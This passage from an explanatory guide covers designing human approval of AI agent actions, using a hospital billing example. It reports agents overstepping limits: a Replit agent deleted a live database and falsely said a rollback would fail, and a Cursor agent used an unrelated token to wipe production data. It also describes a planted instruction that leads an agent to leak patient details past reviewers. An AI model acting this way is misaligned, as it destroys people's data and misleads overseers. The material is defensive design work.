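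Replit apps at the time used one database for both testing and live data, which SaaStr had not realised. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data manually. The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as calling the deletion "unacceptable" and saying the company had started to separate the databases automatically "to prevent this categorically". Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this separation as a beta feature. Replit also announced better rollbacks and a planning-only mode.

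With separate databases, the agent's commands would have deleted only test data. SaaStr agrees that this would have prevented the loss, but points out that Replit still had no way to enforce a freeze.

Separating the test database from the live one protects live data more from changes than from exposure. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can't modify the production database, but for most apps it can read a copy that stays up to date. Reading that copy can help the agent find a fault in a shop's website, but if the copy held patient accounts, it would disclose them to the model. Changes to the database's structure carry over when the user publishes the app, so a column that the agent removes in testing can disappear from the live database too. Replit flags changes that could remove data, lets the user test them on a copy of production and applies them only after the user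 approves.

Separate databases aren't enough if the agent can find a password to the live one. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, was working in a test environment when its login failed. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the agent searched unrelated files, found an access token and used it to delete the production database and its attached backups. According to heise online's *AI agent deletes data*, the founder said that the company had created the token to manage web domains and didn't know it could delete data. The hospital should therefore keep live passwords and tokens out of the test environment and have the live billing system reject connections from that environment.

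### An order of use

The agent should start with data that exposes nobody and move to more realistic data only after it has passed the tests that the safer data allows. For the billing agent, the order could be:

| Stage | Data | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Synthetic accounts with planted errors | In ten runs in a row, the agent corrects every planted duplicate, changes nothing else and stops at every gate |
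| 2 | A masked random sample, without notes | A clerk can explain every correction the agent proposes and every duplicate it misses |
| 3 | A small live sample, under full controls | A clerk agrees with all proposed corrections on a number of accounts fixed beforehand |
| 4 | The live accounts for each run | The reviewer approves the preview, and the real run can start |

The hospital can skip the second stage if masking would alter the fields the agent compares. It should base the number of accounts in the third stage on how many wrong corrections it could tolerate. Even if a clerk agrees with 160 corrections in a row, the agent's true error rate could be almost 2%, or about three wrong corrections a day.

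When a later stage reveals a new kind of error, someone should add an invented version of it to the synthetic accounts and start again from the first stage. Testing should also restart there after a new model, new instructions or an update to the billing system. Repeating the first stage takes little effort because software can do it automatically. OpenSAFELY's *Analysis workflow* describes a similar arrangement, in which the platform reruns each study's code on dummy data whenever a researcher uploads a new version.

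## What to show the person who approves

A reviewer who sees a preview from the live accounts still has to notice what is wrong with it. That is hard when the approval request shows only the next action and the harm comes from earlier steps.

### A permitted file with forbidden contents

Suppose the billing office tells an agent, "Send the insurer only the totals, with no names or account numbers." The file should have 12 rows, one for each charge code. In one run, the notes on a patient's account include a letter from outside the hospital. Someone has planted a request in the letter to send the supporting lines with every billing summary.

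| Step | What the agent does | Why no rule stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 50 accounts, including the planted sentence | The task requires these reads |
| 2 | Writes 12 totals and 50 patient lines to `totals.csv` | The file stays in an internal folder |
| 3 | Asks to send `totals.csv` to the insurer | The tool, the address and the file name are all correct |

Each patient line in totals.csv has a date of birth, a service date, a charge code and an amount. A filter that looks for names and account numbers finds neither, though the insurer could probably identify many of the patients from these details. A clerk who sees only "Send totals.csv to the insurer?" has no reason to refuse.

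*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. In the paper's example, an agent is allowed to send an auditor only invoice totals, but it copies the raw invoice rows into the report. The paper contrasts this with a local violation, such as a message to a forbidden recipient, which a reviewer can recognise from the call itself.

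The same thing can happen without an attacker, since the agent might add the patient lines because they seem helpful. *PrivacyFlow* (2026), a study of how agents leak private information, found that oversharing was the largest cause of leaks in every unprotected agent it analysed. Between 85.6% and 92.3% of the leaks happened on steps where the agent did what the task required, so a reviewer can learn almost nothing about privacy from a report that the step succeeded.

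### Four versions of the same request

Hossain and colleagues tested how much the contents of a request matter. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each volunteer approved or refused 12 requests, six of which broke the user's restrictions, for 960 decisions in all. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with histories of up to 12 steps.

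| Interface | What it adds | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | The tool's actual arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | The user's original instruction and every earlier step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
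| Combined consequence | A statement of what the action and the earlier steps do together | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

The last interface quotes the user's instruction, shows the exact action next to the file's history, and puts one statement just above the buttons. In the invoice example, the statement begins, "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The reviewer can open the recorded events behind the statement. The interface doesn't label the action a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the action with the instruction.

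Compared with the conventional prompt, this interface cut unsafe approvals by more than half, but reviewers took twice as long and refused more legitimate requests. If nearly all of the billing office's 40 daily requests were legitimate, the study's rates would mean about six wrong refusals a day instead of three. The real numbers would probably be lower, because half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, which gave them good reason to be suspicious. Clerks who rarely see bad requests might also miss more of them.

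The comparison between the combined-consequence interface and the chronological log matters most for designers. Both contain the same facts, so any difference in results must come from how the facts are arranged, chance, or differences between the two groups of volunteers. Outperforming the conventional prompt shows only that reviewers need evidence, because that prompt leaves out most of it.

That difference was between 39 and 29 unsafe approvals, each out of 120. After adjusting for the scenarios and for differences between volunteers, Hossain and colleagues estimated a reduction of 7.9 percentage points. Under their statistical model, there is a 95% probability that the true difference lies between a reduction of 19.7 points and an increase of 3.8 (the 95% credible interval). Because this range includes zero, the arrangement may have made no difference.

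The interval is wide because only 20 people used each interface. One person's 12 decisions tend to resemble each other, so 240 decisions from 20 people carry less information than they would from 240 people. The volunteers were also about five seconds faster with the combined statement than with the log, and the interval for that difference just excludes zero. The hospital therefore has good reason to include the instruction and the history in its requests. The evidence for summarising them in one statement is weaker but still favourable.

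Even with the best interface, volunteers approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, including 7 of 40 local violations, where the problem was visible in the call itself. The interface gave no advantage when a violation depended on a chain of several steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests whether they saw the log or the combined statement. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one sentence may be too compressed to explain such a chain, and that a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation might work better.

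### How software can trace a file's origins

Like the agent's closing summary after a dry run, its own account of a file's origins is poor evidence. Hossain and colleagues designed a monitor that works from recorded events instead:

1. A recorder stores each tool call with its actual arguments and effects.
2. A tracker links files and records to show which came from which, where copies went and who gained access.
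3. Before a consequential action, the monitor works out what the action would do, given that history.
4. It compares the result with the user's restrictions and returns a verdict.

When an agent writes a new file z′ after reading sources z₁ to zₖ, the tracker applies this rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ L(z₂) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

Here L(z) is the set of sources from which z descends. The new file inherits the sources of every input the agent used, even if the agent copied nothing from some of them. This overstates the file's origins but avoids silently dropping a sensitive source.

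For the billing agent, checking ancestry alone would flag every run, just as data labels would, because even a correct file of totals comes from 50 patient accounts. The monitor also needs a record of what the agent did with the accounts. If the export tool runs a database query, the recorder can store the query, which shows that 12 rows are sums and 50 are copies. If the model types the file itself, the software can record only that the model had read the accounts. The hospital should therefore have ordinary code calculate the totals.

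The monitor's verdict is "allowed", "violation" or "unknown". It returns "unknown" rather than "allowed" when its record of the relevant history is incomplete, for example because the agent passed the file through an outside service that keeps no log.

The researchers also tested the monitor as an automatic gate, with no person involved. An agent based on Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, carried out a forbidden action in 52 of 120 attacked runs when the software approved everything, and in 6 when the monitor blocked violations and unknowns. The number of harmless runs it completed fell from 104 to 100 out of 120. Results were similar for a second small model, where forbidden actions fell from 58 to 7 and completed harmless runs from 110 to 106. The comparison favors the monitor, because a human reviewer would have refused some of the requests that the software approved.

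In a separate test on 120 forbidden actions, the monitor flagged 107, returned "unknown" for 6 and missed 7. It also flagged 5 of 120 harmless actions and returned "unknown" for 2 more. At that rate, it would wrongly stop about one of the hospital's 20 daily messages to the insurer.

Hossain and colleagues then removed parts of the monitor to see how much each contributed. The complete version caught 69 of 80 cumulative violations. It caught 48 without the links between files and 16 without any memory of earlier steps. Without the user's restrictions, it caught 30 and its false alerts rose from 5 to 15, so a general warning that a file is sensitive is a poor substitute for the office's own instruction.

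The monitor also needs nearly complete records. When the researchers withheld some of the events, it caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every "unknown" reduced the harmless work completed to 76.7%. They suggest sending the "unknown" cases to a person, with a note of what is missing. That seems right for the hospital too, as long as the request doesn't use the agent's explanation in place of the missing records.

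A violation that the monitor misses is especially dangerous because the reviewer then gets a false reassurance. The volunteers in the interface study saw only accurate statements, so the study can't show how often people would catch a false one.

### Effects instead of commands

*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026), a developer's guide, recommends leaving the model's explanation out of the evidence shown to the approver, because the same model chose the action. It recommends showing the actual arguments and an impact line that ordinary code calculates. In Holloran's example, the impact line "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" makes the mistake obvious, while the model's explanation, "I'm processing the customer's refund", hides it.

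As with the 812-row update, a person may not be able to tell from the exact call what it would do. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 31 of them, an uninformative approval prompt was among the causes. They also give an example in which a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file. The prompt contained a dense line of code with an error check, the replacement and a search, though the effect was simply that "hello" became "replaced". (People report failures more often than uneventful approvals, so the 31 cases don't show how common bad prompts are.)

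A dry run can show the approver what a command would change. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Caper, a system that runs a coding agent's command in an isolated copy of its workspace and reports what changed. A second model then allows the command or rolls it back. The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, and on 102 harmless versions with the same request and command.

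When the approving model saw the conversation and the command but not the command's effects, harm occurred in 17.6% of the dangerous tasks, and the model blocked 61.8% of their harmless counterparts. When it also saw a report of the observed effects, these figures fell to 7.8% and 1.0%. Predicted effects were not an adequate substitute for observed ones. When the model had to predict what the command would do, harm fell to 3.9%, but it still blocked 61.8% of the harmless counterparts because it couldn't confirm they were safe.

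The reviewer here was a model, and people may respond differently. But neither a person nor a model can tell a dangerous command from an identical harmless one without seeing what each does. When the report left out the line-by-line changes to files, harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. In one case, a routine database update would also have deleted three tables, and the model blocked it because the report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes.

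The report can also be short. In a larger test, its median size was 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw record of what the command did. It always shows how much activity it leaves out.

For outgoing messages, the person who approves most needs to see the text the recipient will read. In a study of students using a general-purpose agent, nearly all were dissatisfied when the agent sent an email without showing it to them first. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), which reports the study, recommends a draft preview like the compose window of an email program. The billing clerk also needs to see the attachment in the preview, since it may be wrong even if the email's text is correct.

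### Why a clearer display can mislead

A well-organised request can make reviewers more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies in which employees of a large technology company, 12 in each study, checked the work of Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. Its standard display lists every step with text and screenshots. Participants found the display wordy and hard to return to after a break.

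In the second study, participants judged finished answers using three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with text that linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between the summaries, so the ranking is tentative. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often wrote that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

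For the third study, the researchers combined the list of requirements and assumptions with the full history and linked each item to its evidence. When participants spotted a wrong answer, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the standard one. Overall accuracy rose only from 72.9% to 77.1%, a difference of two answers out of 48.

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the small gain came from two more correct judgements of answers that were right. Participants were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer with the new display, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the old one. With so few people, the size of this effect is very uncertain.

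The new display marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross, and the researchers suspect that the ticks encouraged misplaced confidence. They had written the marks by hand to match the agent's own record, so the display showed a tick even when the agent wrongly recorded that it had met a requirement. Hossain and colleagues' interface avoids this problem in principle by using independently recorded events and showing no verdict. The tasks also differed: participants in one study judged whether an answer was correct, while those in the other decided whether to allow an action.

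People also read too much into a passed automatic check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes made errors the automatic checks didn't catch. Although the instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, participants missed 43 of 71 such errors, and in 34 of those 43 cases (79%) they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the error and 5.8 on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time presumably went into fixing the error.

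A billing request can show a specific result, such as "The address matches the insurer's registered address", and list what the software didn't check. It should not use a general green tick or the word "safe". It should also state the agent's assumptions. Participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies valued seeing assumptions, and some used them to find errors.

### What the reviewer need not see

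Showing the reviewer more evidence can expose more patient data. To decide on the message to the insurer, the clerk needs to know that the file contains 50 patient lines and which fields they include, but doesn't need to see any patient's date of birth. Similarly, when a password or key appears in a command's output, Caper's reports name the kind of secret but never copy its value.

The clerk needs more detail to review a correction, because they have to compare two charges. *Case study on communicating with research ethics committees about minimizing risk* describes MiNDFIRL, prototype software for people who decide whether two records belong to the same person. It masks identifying details and reveals more only when the reviewer needs them. It also calculates the privacy risk of what the reviewer has opened and limits the total. In controlled experiments, this approach improved privacy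 while still supporting decisions, but the results suggest overly strict masking can make decisions worse.

The hospital could likewise hide names and notes at first, let the clerk open a field, and log each time someone does. If requests go out by email or chat, the notification should contain only a link to the billing system, so that it doesn't create another copy of the data.

Software that detects personal details can help with masking, but it misses some in agents' messages, as it does in nursing notes. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (2025) tested a detector based on GPT-4o on 2,250 messages written by agents. The detector raised 3 false alarms and missed 61 disclosures, about one in six. A newer model missed about one in 24 but raised more false alarms.

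### A model approval request

The table shows what the clerk could see before the faulty file goes to the insurer.

| Line | What the clerk sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction | "Send the insurer only the totals, with no names or account numbers." | The office's exact words |
| Exact action | Send one email with the attachment `totals.csv`. Open the email and file. | The held tool call |
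| Destination | The insurer's registered claims address, with no other recipients | The tool call, checked against the address list |
| Row count | 62 rows. The last ten approved files had 12 each. | A program that counts the rows |
| Derivation | 12 rows are sums of charges. 50 rows are copies from 50 patient accounts. | The recorded export query |
| Combined consequence | The insurer would receive the date of birth, service date, charge code and amount for each of 50 patients. | The derivation and the tool call |
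| Reversibility | The hospital can't recall the email or ensure that the insurer deletes every copy. | The hospital's rule for outside messages |
| Masked | Dates of birth and amounts. The system logs any row you open. | The hospital's masking rule |
| Not checked | Whether the insurer could identify the patients | A fixed list of what the software can't check |

The row count alone should make a clerk pause, and the consequence line contradicts the instruction. Once the hospital has seen this failure, it should add a rule that blocks any export with patient-level rows, so that clerks don't have to catch it again. The approval request is mainly for catching failures that no rule covers yet.

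The request for the eight corrections needs different evidence. For each pair of charges, the clerk could see this:

| | First charge | Second charge |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory batch | 4470 | 4471 |
| Test and date | Blood count, 3 November | Blood count, 3 November |
| Amount | $30 | $30 |
| Proposed action | Keep | Reverse |

Below the pair, the request would state the agent's assumption that two charges with the same account, test and date bill one test twice. It would also give the number of blood samples the laboratory received from the patient that day. If there was one sample, the second charge is almost certainly a duplicate. If there were two, the clerk should refuse the correction. The request would open with the totals from the preview: eight charges, eight accounts and $240.

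The clerk also needs suitable ways to respond. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three buttons (approve, reject and modify) and a clear statement of what happens if nobody responds. In that case, the agent should wait. For the corrections, the clerk should be able to refuse one pair and approve the other seven. Holloran advises returning a short reason with each refusal so that the agent can correct itself. For the message to the insurer, the clerk could write, "Remove the patient lines and send only the 12 totals." The agent would then create a new file, which would need its own approval.

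## Carrying out exactly what was approved

A clerk may approve the eight corrections an hour after the agent proposed them. By then, the program that runs the agent may have restarted, and someone may have edited one of the accounts. The software still has to carry out exactly the corrections the clerk approved.

### Saving the paused run

People can take hours to answer an approval request, so most frameworks let the agent's program shut down in the meantime. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents lets the program either wait indefinitely or defer the decision, exit and resume later from the saved session.

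OpenAI tells developers to resume from the saved state after an approval instead of starting a new turn. In a new turn, the model might write a different call. The clerk approved the saved call, so the software should run that one.

The agent may also change while a request awaits approval. OpenAI recommends storing a version marker with the saved run, so that the matching code can load it after a change to the model, instructions or tools. This requires keeping old versions of the agent working. A simpler option is for the hospital to cancel all open requests whenever it updates the agent and let the new version propose the corrections again.

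### Tying the decision to one action

Software can tie a decision to an action with a hash, a short code computed from a longer text. Changing even one character of the text gives a different code. For each correction, the software could compute

fingerprint = HMAC(key, tool, arguments, destination, data versions, expiry)

where HMAC is a type of hash that also needs a secret key, so nobody without the key can produce a valid fingerprint. The software computes the fingerprint before it asks for approval and stores it where the agent can't write. Just before execution, it computes the fingerprint again from the saved call and the current data, and it runs the call only if the two match.

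One of the eight corrections might have these inputs:

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool | Reverse a charge |
| Arguments | Charge 88213 |
| Destination | The live billing system |
| Data versions | Charge 88213, version 1. Charge 87406, version 1. One blood sample that day. |
| Expiry | 17:00 today |

Charge 87406 is the copy that the patient should still pay. The agent won't change it, but the clerk's decision depends on it, so the fingerprint has to cover it. For the message to the insurer, the fingerprint should cover the full email address, the text and the contents of the attachment. The file name isn't enough, because `totals.csv` can keep its name while its contents change.

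European payment law has a similar rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) covers online payments in which the payer proves their identity in at least two ways, such as with a password and a phone, which produces an authentication code. Under Article 5, the payer must be aware of the amount and the payee, and the code works only for that amount and payee, so changing either invalidates it. The payment provider must also protect the information on the payer's screen from alteration. Under Article 4, the provider may accept each code only once.

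If the payer approves a batch, the code covers the total and the payees, but not each amount. That would not be specific enough for the billing office, because all eight corrections are for $30, so eight different charges would have the same total. The hospital should give each correction its own fingerprint.

The regulation also requires this authentication when a payer changes their list of trusted payees. The hospital should likewise require approval for any change to the insurer's registered address, because every later check of the destination relies on that address.

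### How Terraform refuses an old plan

Terraform, an infrastructure tool, can save a preview of its changes as a plan and later carry out that same plan. According to HashiCorp's *Create a Terraform plan*, applying a saved plan makes only the changes listed in it. Terraform doesn't ask for approval at that point, so the team needs its own process to make sure someone reviews the plan first.

Terraform keeps a record of the infrastructure it manages, called the state. A reply on HashiCorp's user forum, in *Question on "Error: Saved plan is stale"*, explains how it detects an outdated plan:

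1. Each series of state records has a fixed identifier, the "lineage", and each new record in the series gets a higher number, the "serial".
2. The saved plan includes the lineage and serial of the state it was based on.
3. When someone applies the plan, Terraform fetches the latest state and compares both values.
4. If either differs, Terraform refuses the plan.

Terraform also will not apply a plan if anyone has upgraded Terraform or its plugins since the plan was made, according to HashiCorp's *Running Terraform in automation*. Applying one plan invalidates all others based on the same state, so HashiCorp recommends having only one plan waiting for approval at a time.

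Another forum reply, in *Showing what has changed on stale plan*, notes that this check can make Terraform reject a plan even when nothing meaningful has changed. The check can also miss a real change, because it compares Terraform's own records, and editing a server directly doesn't update them.

If the hospital used a single serial number for the whole billing database, any patient's payment would invalidate every open request. Giving each charge its own version number avoids this and lets several requests stay open at the same time.

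### Eight corrections and one changed account

Suppose a clerk edits one of the eight accounts while the request is waiting:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The agent proposes eight corrections worth $240. The software saves the run and a fingerprint for each correction. |
| 10:40 | A clerk notices the duplicate on the fifth account and reverses charge 87406 by hand. |
| 11:15 | The reviewer, who opened the request before 10:40, approves all eight. |
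| 11:15 | The software recomputes the fingerprints. Seven match, but the fifth doesn't, because charge 87406 is now at version 2. |
| 11:15 | The software reverses seven charges worth $210 and tells the agent that the fifth account has changed. |
| 11:16 | The agent reads the fifth account again, finds only one active charge and drops the correction. |

If the software had checked only charge 88213, it would have found no change and reversed the patient's only remaining charge.

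The agent would need a new approval to correct the fifth account. The new request should state what changed, for example "A clerk reversed the first charge at 10:40." A fingerprint shows only that something is different, so the software should also keep the list of versions.

The software must check and change each pair of charges in a single database transaction that locks both. Otherwise, a clerk could edit one of the charges between the check and the change. The locks last only a fraction of a second because the reviewer decides before the transaction starts.

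The software should also recheck permissions at this point. Holloran points out that people's roles can change while a request sits in a queue. If the reviewer moved to another department at 11:00, an approval at 11:15 shouldn't count.

### Partial approval and edits

In the example, the reviewer approved eight corrections and the software carried out seven. That is reasonable because each correction concerns a different patient and is right or wrong regardless of the others. If the changes depended on each other, such as removing a charge from one account and adding it to another, the software should carry out all of them or none. The request should state which rule applies.

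The reviewer can also approve some corrections and leave others undecided. In OpenAI's toolkit, the approved calls can go ahead while the undecided ones pause the run again. The hospital should hold the export until the reviewer has decided on every correction, because the totals depend on them.

Some frameworks let the reviewer edit a call before approving it. *Human-in-the-loop*, the documentation for LangChain, another agent toolkit, advises keeping these edits small because a large one may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool more than once. By default, LangChain's newer approval mode adds a note telling the model that a reviewer replaced the call and that it shouldn't repeat the original. An edited call is a new action, and the original preview isn't a reliable guide to what it will do, so the software should compute a new fingerprint and show a new preview.

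### How long an approval lasts

The hospital needs one time limit on how long a request can wait for an answer and another on how long an approval stays valid if the software can't act on it immediately. Version checks don't replace these limits, because they catch only changes in the data that the fingerprint covers. For example, they would miss a dispute over a charge if the patient had phoned to raise it but nobody had entered it in the billing system.

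The payment regulation offers little guidance on how long an approval should last, because Articles 4 and 5 set no lifetime for a payment code and the five-minute limit applies to inactivity after a payer logs in to an account. For the billing office, a request could expire at the end of the working day. An approval could expire after ten minutes, which leaves time to retry if the billing system is briefly unavailable. Neither number comes from research, so the hospital should adjust them after seeing how often requests expire.

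Standing approvals also need a limit. If someone approves a tool for the rest of a run, OpenAI's toolkit saves that approval with the run, so it still applies if the run resumes the next morning. The hospital should turn this option off for tools that change or disclose restricted data.

### What silence means

For restricted data, the software should treat silence or an unclear answer as a refusal. If nobody answers, eight duplicate charges stay on the accounts for another day, which somebody can easily fix. If the software treated silence as approval, it could send patients' details to the insurer because the reviewer was ill and didn't answer. In Anthropic's example program, any reply other than "y" denies the call.

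Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows how to build this into an agent. In its examples, the software sends a reminder after four hours, escalates to a manager after a day and stops waiting after seven days, when the developer can escalate or reject the request. Escalation is useful when a delay would do harm, as long as it only passes the question to someone else with the authority to answer it.

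Claude Code can run an organisation's own checking program before each tool call. If that program crashes or times out, the call usually goes ahead, but Anthropic provides a setting that blocks it instead. The hospital should turn on that setting and test it by making the program crash or time out.

### Running each action once

An approved action can run twice if the reviewer double-clicks, or if the program crashes after acting but before recording the result. Holloran's solution is to label each effect with the ID of its tool call and refuse to carry out an effect with the same ID again.

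For corrections, the software can save this ID in the same transaction as the change, so that the database keeps both or neither. An email can't be part of a database transaction. If the program crashes just after sending the file, its records won't show whether the insurer received it. The software should therefore record "sending" before it emails the file. If it later finds that entry without a result, it should ask a person to check the mail server's log before resending the file.

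### How three frameworks pause and resume

OpenAI, LangChain and Cloudflare all save a paused run, but they resume it in different ways. The table covers Cloudflare's Code Mode, in which the model writes a program that calls the tools.

| | OpenAI | LangChain | Cloudflare |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it saves | The state of the run, which the developer can store as text | The state of the run, under an ID | The pending call and a log of finished calls |
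| How it matches answers to calls | By call ID | By position in a list, or by request ID in the newer mode | By the ID of the program's run |
| How it resumes | From the point where it paused | From the start of the step that paused | By running the same program again, with saved results for finished calls |
| How long it waits | As long as the developer keeps the state | Indefinitely | Until an expiry time that the developer sets |

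LangChain's method needs the most care. Its *Interrupts* warns that when a run resumes, it repeats everything in the step that came before the pause. A step that writes a log entry and then asks for approval will therefore write the entry twice. LangChain advises developers to put such actions after the pause or in a separate step.

The approval rule may run again when the software resumes after a review. It must give the same result as before, or the software could ignore the reviewer's answer. A rule that depends only on the saved arguments will give the same result both times.

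When a reviewer answers several requests at once, matching answers by ID is safer than matching them by position, because a missing answer can't shift the others onto the wrong requests. LangChain recommends the newer mode for new agents and plans to make it the default. But if answers are sent together and one is invalid, the other calls may run while their requests still appear open, and answering those requests again would run the calls twice. LangChain suggests validating the answers first or sending them one at a time.

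None of these mechanisms checks whether a patient's charges have changed, because a general framework contains no code specific to the billing database. The hospital has to build that check into its own correction tool.

### What the agent may do after a refusal

After a refusal, the agent usually receives a short message and continues. LangChain's default message tells the model that the tool did not run and not to retry the same call unless the user asks. LangChain's "respond" option, meant for questions to the user, returns the reviewer's words as a successful tool result. LangChain warns against using it to refuse an action, because the model would treat the action as having succeeded.

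Telling the model about a refusal doesn't guarantee that it will comply, so the software should enforce the refusal. If the reviewer refuses to reverse charge 88213, the software should block every change to that charge for the rest of the run, whichever tool the agent uses. The agent could still read the accounts it already has permission to read, continue with the other corrections, or propose a different solution, which would need its own approval. After two or three refusals in a run, the software should stop the agent and let a person take over, since further proposals would mostly wear down the reviewer.

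### What the log should hold

An auditor should be able to reconstruct what the agent proposed, what the reviewer saw, who decided and what the software then did. Cloudflare's sample audit table records the run, the decision, the person, the time and an optional reason. It doesn't record the action or its result, and it has no entry for a request that expired.

Cloudflare calls this log immutable, but the sample creates an ordinary database table in the agent's own storage, where code could change or delete the entries. The hospital should send its log to a separate system where the agent's login can't edit anything.

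For the correction to the fifth account, the log could contain this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Request | Request 3107, correction 5 of 8, 10:00 |
| Agent | Agent version 14, model version, approval rules version 6 |
| Action | Reverse charge 88213, with its fingerprint |
| Evidence | A link to the stored preview, with a fingerprint of the page the reviewer saw |
| Decision | Approved by employee 552 at 11:15 |
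| Check before execution | Failed: charge 87406 changed from version 1 to version 2 |
| Result | Not carried out, no new request |

The log contains no names, dates of birth or diagnoses. An auditor who needs them can follow the link to the billing system, which applies its usual access rules and records the visit. Reviewers should choose their reasons from a list, because someone will eventually type a patient's name into a free-text box. The secret key in the fingerprint also protects privacy, because with an ordinary hash anyone could test guesses about a patient's details until one matched.

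Even so, anyone who can look up a charge number can identify the patient, so the log needs protection, as the saved run does. OpenAI lets developers leave sensitive application data out of the saved state, but the conversation presumably has to stay for the agent to continue from it. The hospital should encrypt saved runs and delete each one when it finishes or its last request expires. It should keep the log for as long as its auditors need it.

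## Keeping reviewers attentive and asking less often

Fingerprints and logs protect a reviewer's decision, but the reviewer may have made it without reading the request. Approval fatigue is one cause, and the usual remedy is to ask less often. An organisation can do that with standing rules, tighter permissions, grouped requests, approved plans or a second model that decides in the reviewer's place.

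### An experiment with 1,053 testers

For a study published in August 2026, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to the automated reviewer in Claude Code.

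| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while the automated reviewer blocked 89%. Requiring both to approve a command before it ran would have blocked 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the 937 the automated reviewer blocked alone.

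About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more prompts. The automated reviewer's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue is a plausible reason for the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late groups were different people. If testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts than those who read carefully, that would account for part of the drop. Fatigue also can't explain why about 83% of the testers who saw the command early failed to block it.

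The setting may explain some of that. Nothing in the project belonged to the testers, and approving a destructive command in a throwaway environment isn't entirely unreasonable. The rarity of bad commands probably matters too. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, half the requests were unsafe, and volunteers refused 45% of the unsafe ones even with the barest prompt. Anthropic's testers met one bad command among many harmless ones, as people do in real work.

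The experiment is strong evidence that people approve dangerous shell commands during coding sessions. It is weaker evidence that a billing clerk would make similar mistakes, because the clerk compares two charges on a screen and knows what a duplicate looks like. Anthropic also sells the automated reviewer and doesn't report how many harmless commands the reviewer would have blocked in this experiment.

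### What approval rates reveal

In everyday use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many people click by reflex, but a high approval rate alone can't establish that. If one in 100 of the billing office's requests were wrong, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them, and a reviewer who never read anything would approve 100%.

Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, so they evidently do read some of its requests. The 39% doesn't measure how well they spot danger, though, because people can also reject a plan when they would prefer another approach.

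Surveys of developers support the experiment's findings. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code and 67% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who knew of none (43%). The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. A training session about past incidents may therefore do little to make clerks more attentive.

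Too many prompts also lead people to remove them. Zhong and colleagues found that user review contributed to 105 of their 290 reports of agents misusing files, and in 80 of those the user had let the agent act without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, describes the same problem in Codex. It mentions a settings file that always allowed a command for starting a second copy of Codex with no restrictions.

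Web browsers had a similar problem in the 2000s, when they began to warn people about sites whose security certificates looked wrong. Wang and colleagues recount that most users ignored the early warnings and some experts wanted to abolish them. Researchers instead simplified the wording, reduced the number of warnings and made the safe choice automatic, and far more people then heeded the warnings. The last two changes took decisions away from the user. The parallel is limited, because calculation can check a certificate but can't settle whether a patient really had two blood tests.

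### Standing rules

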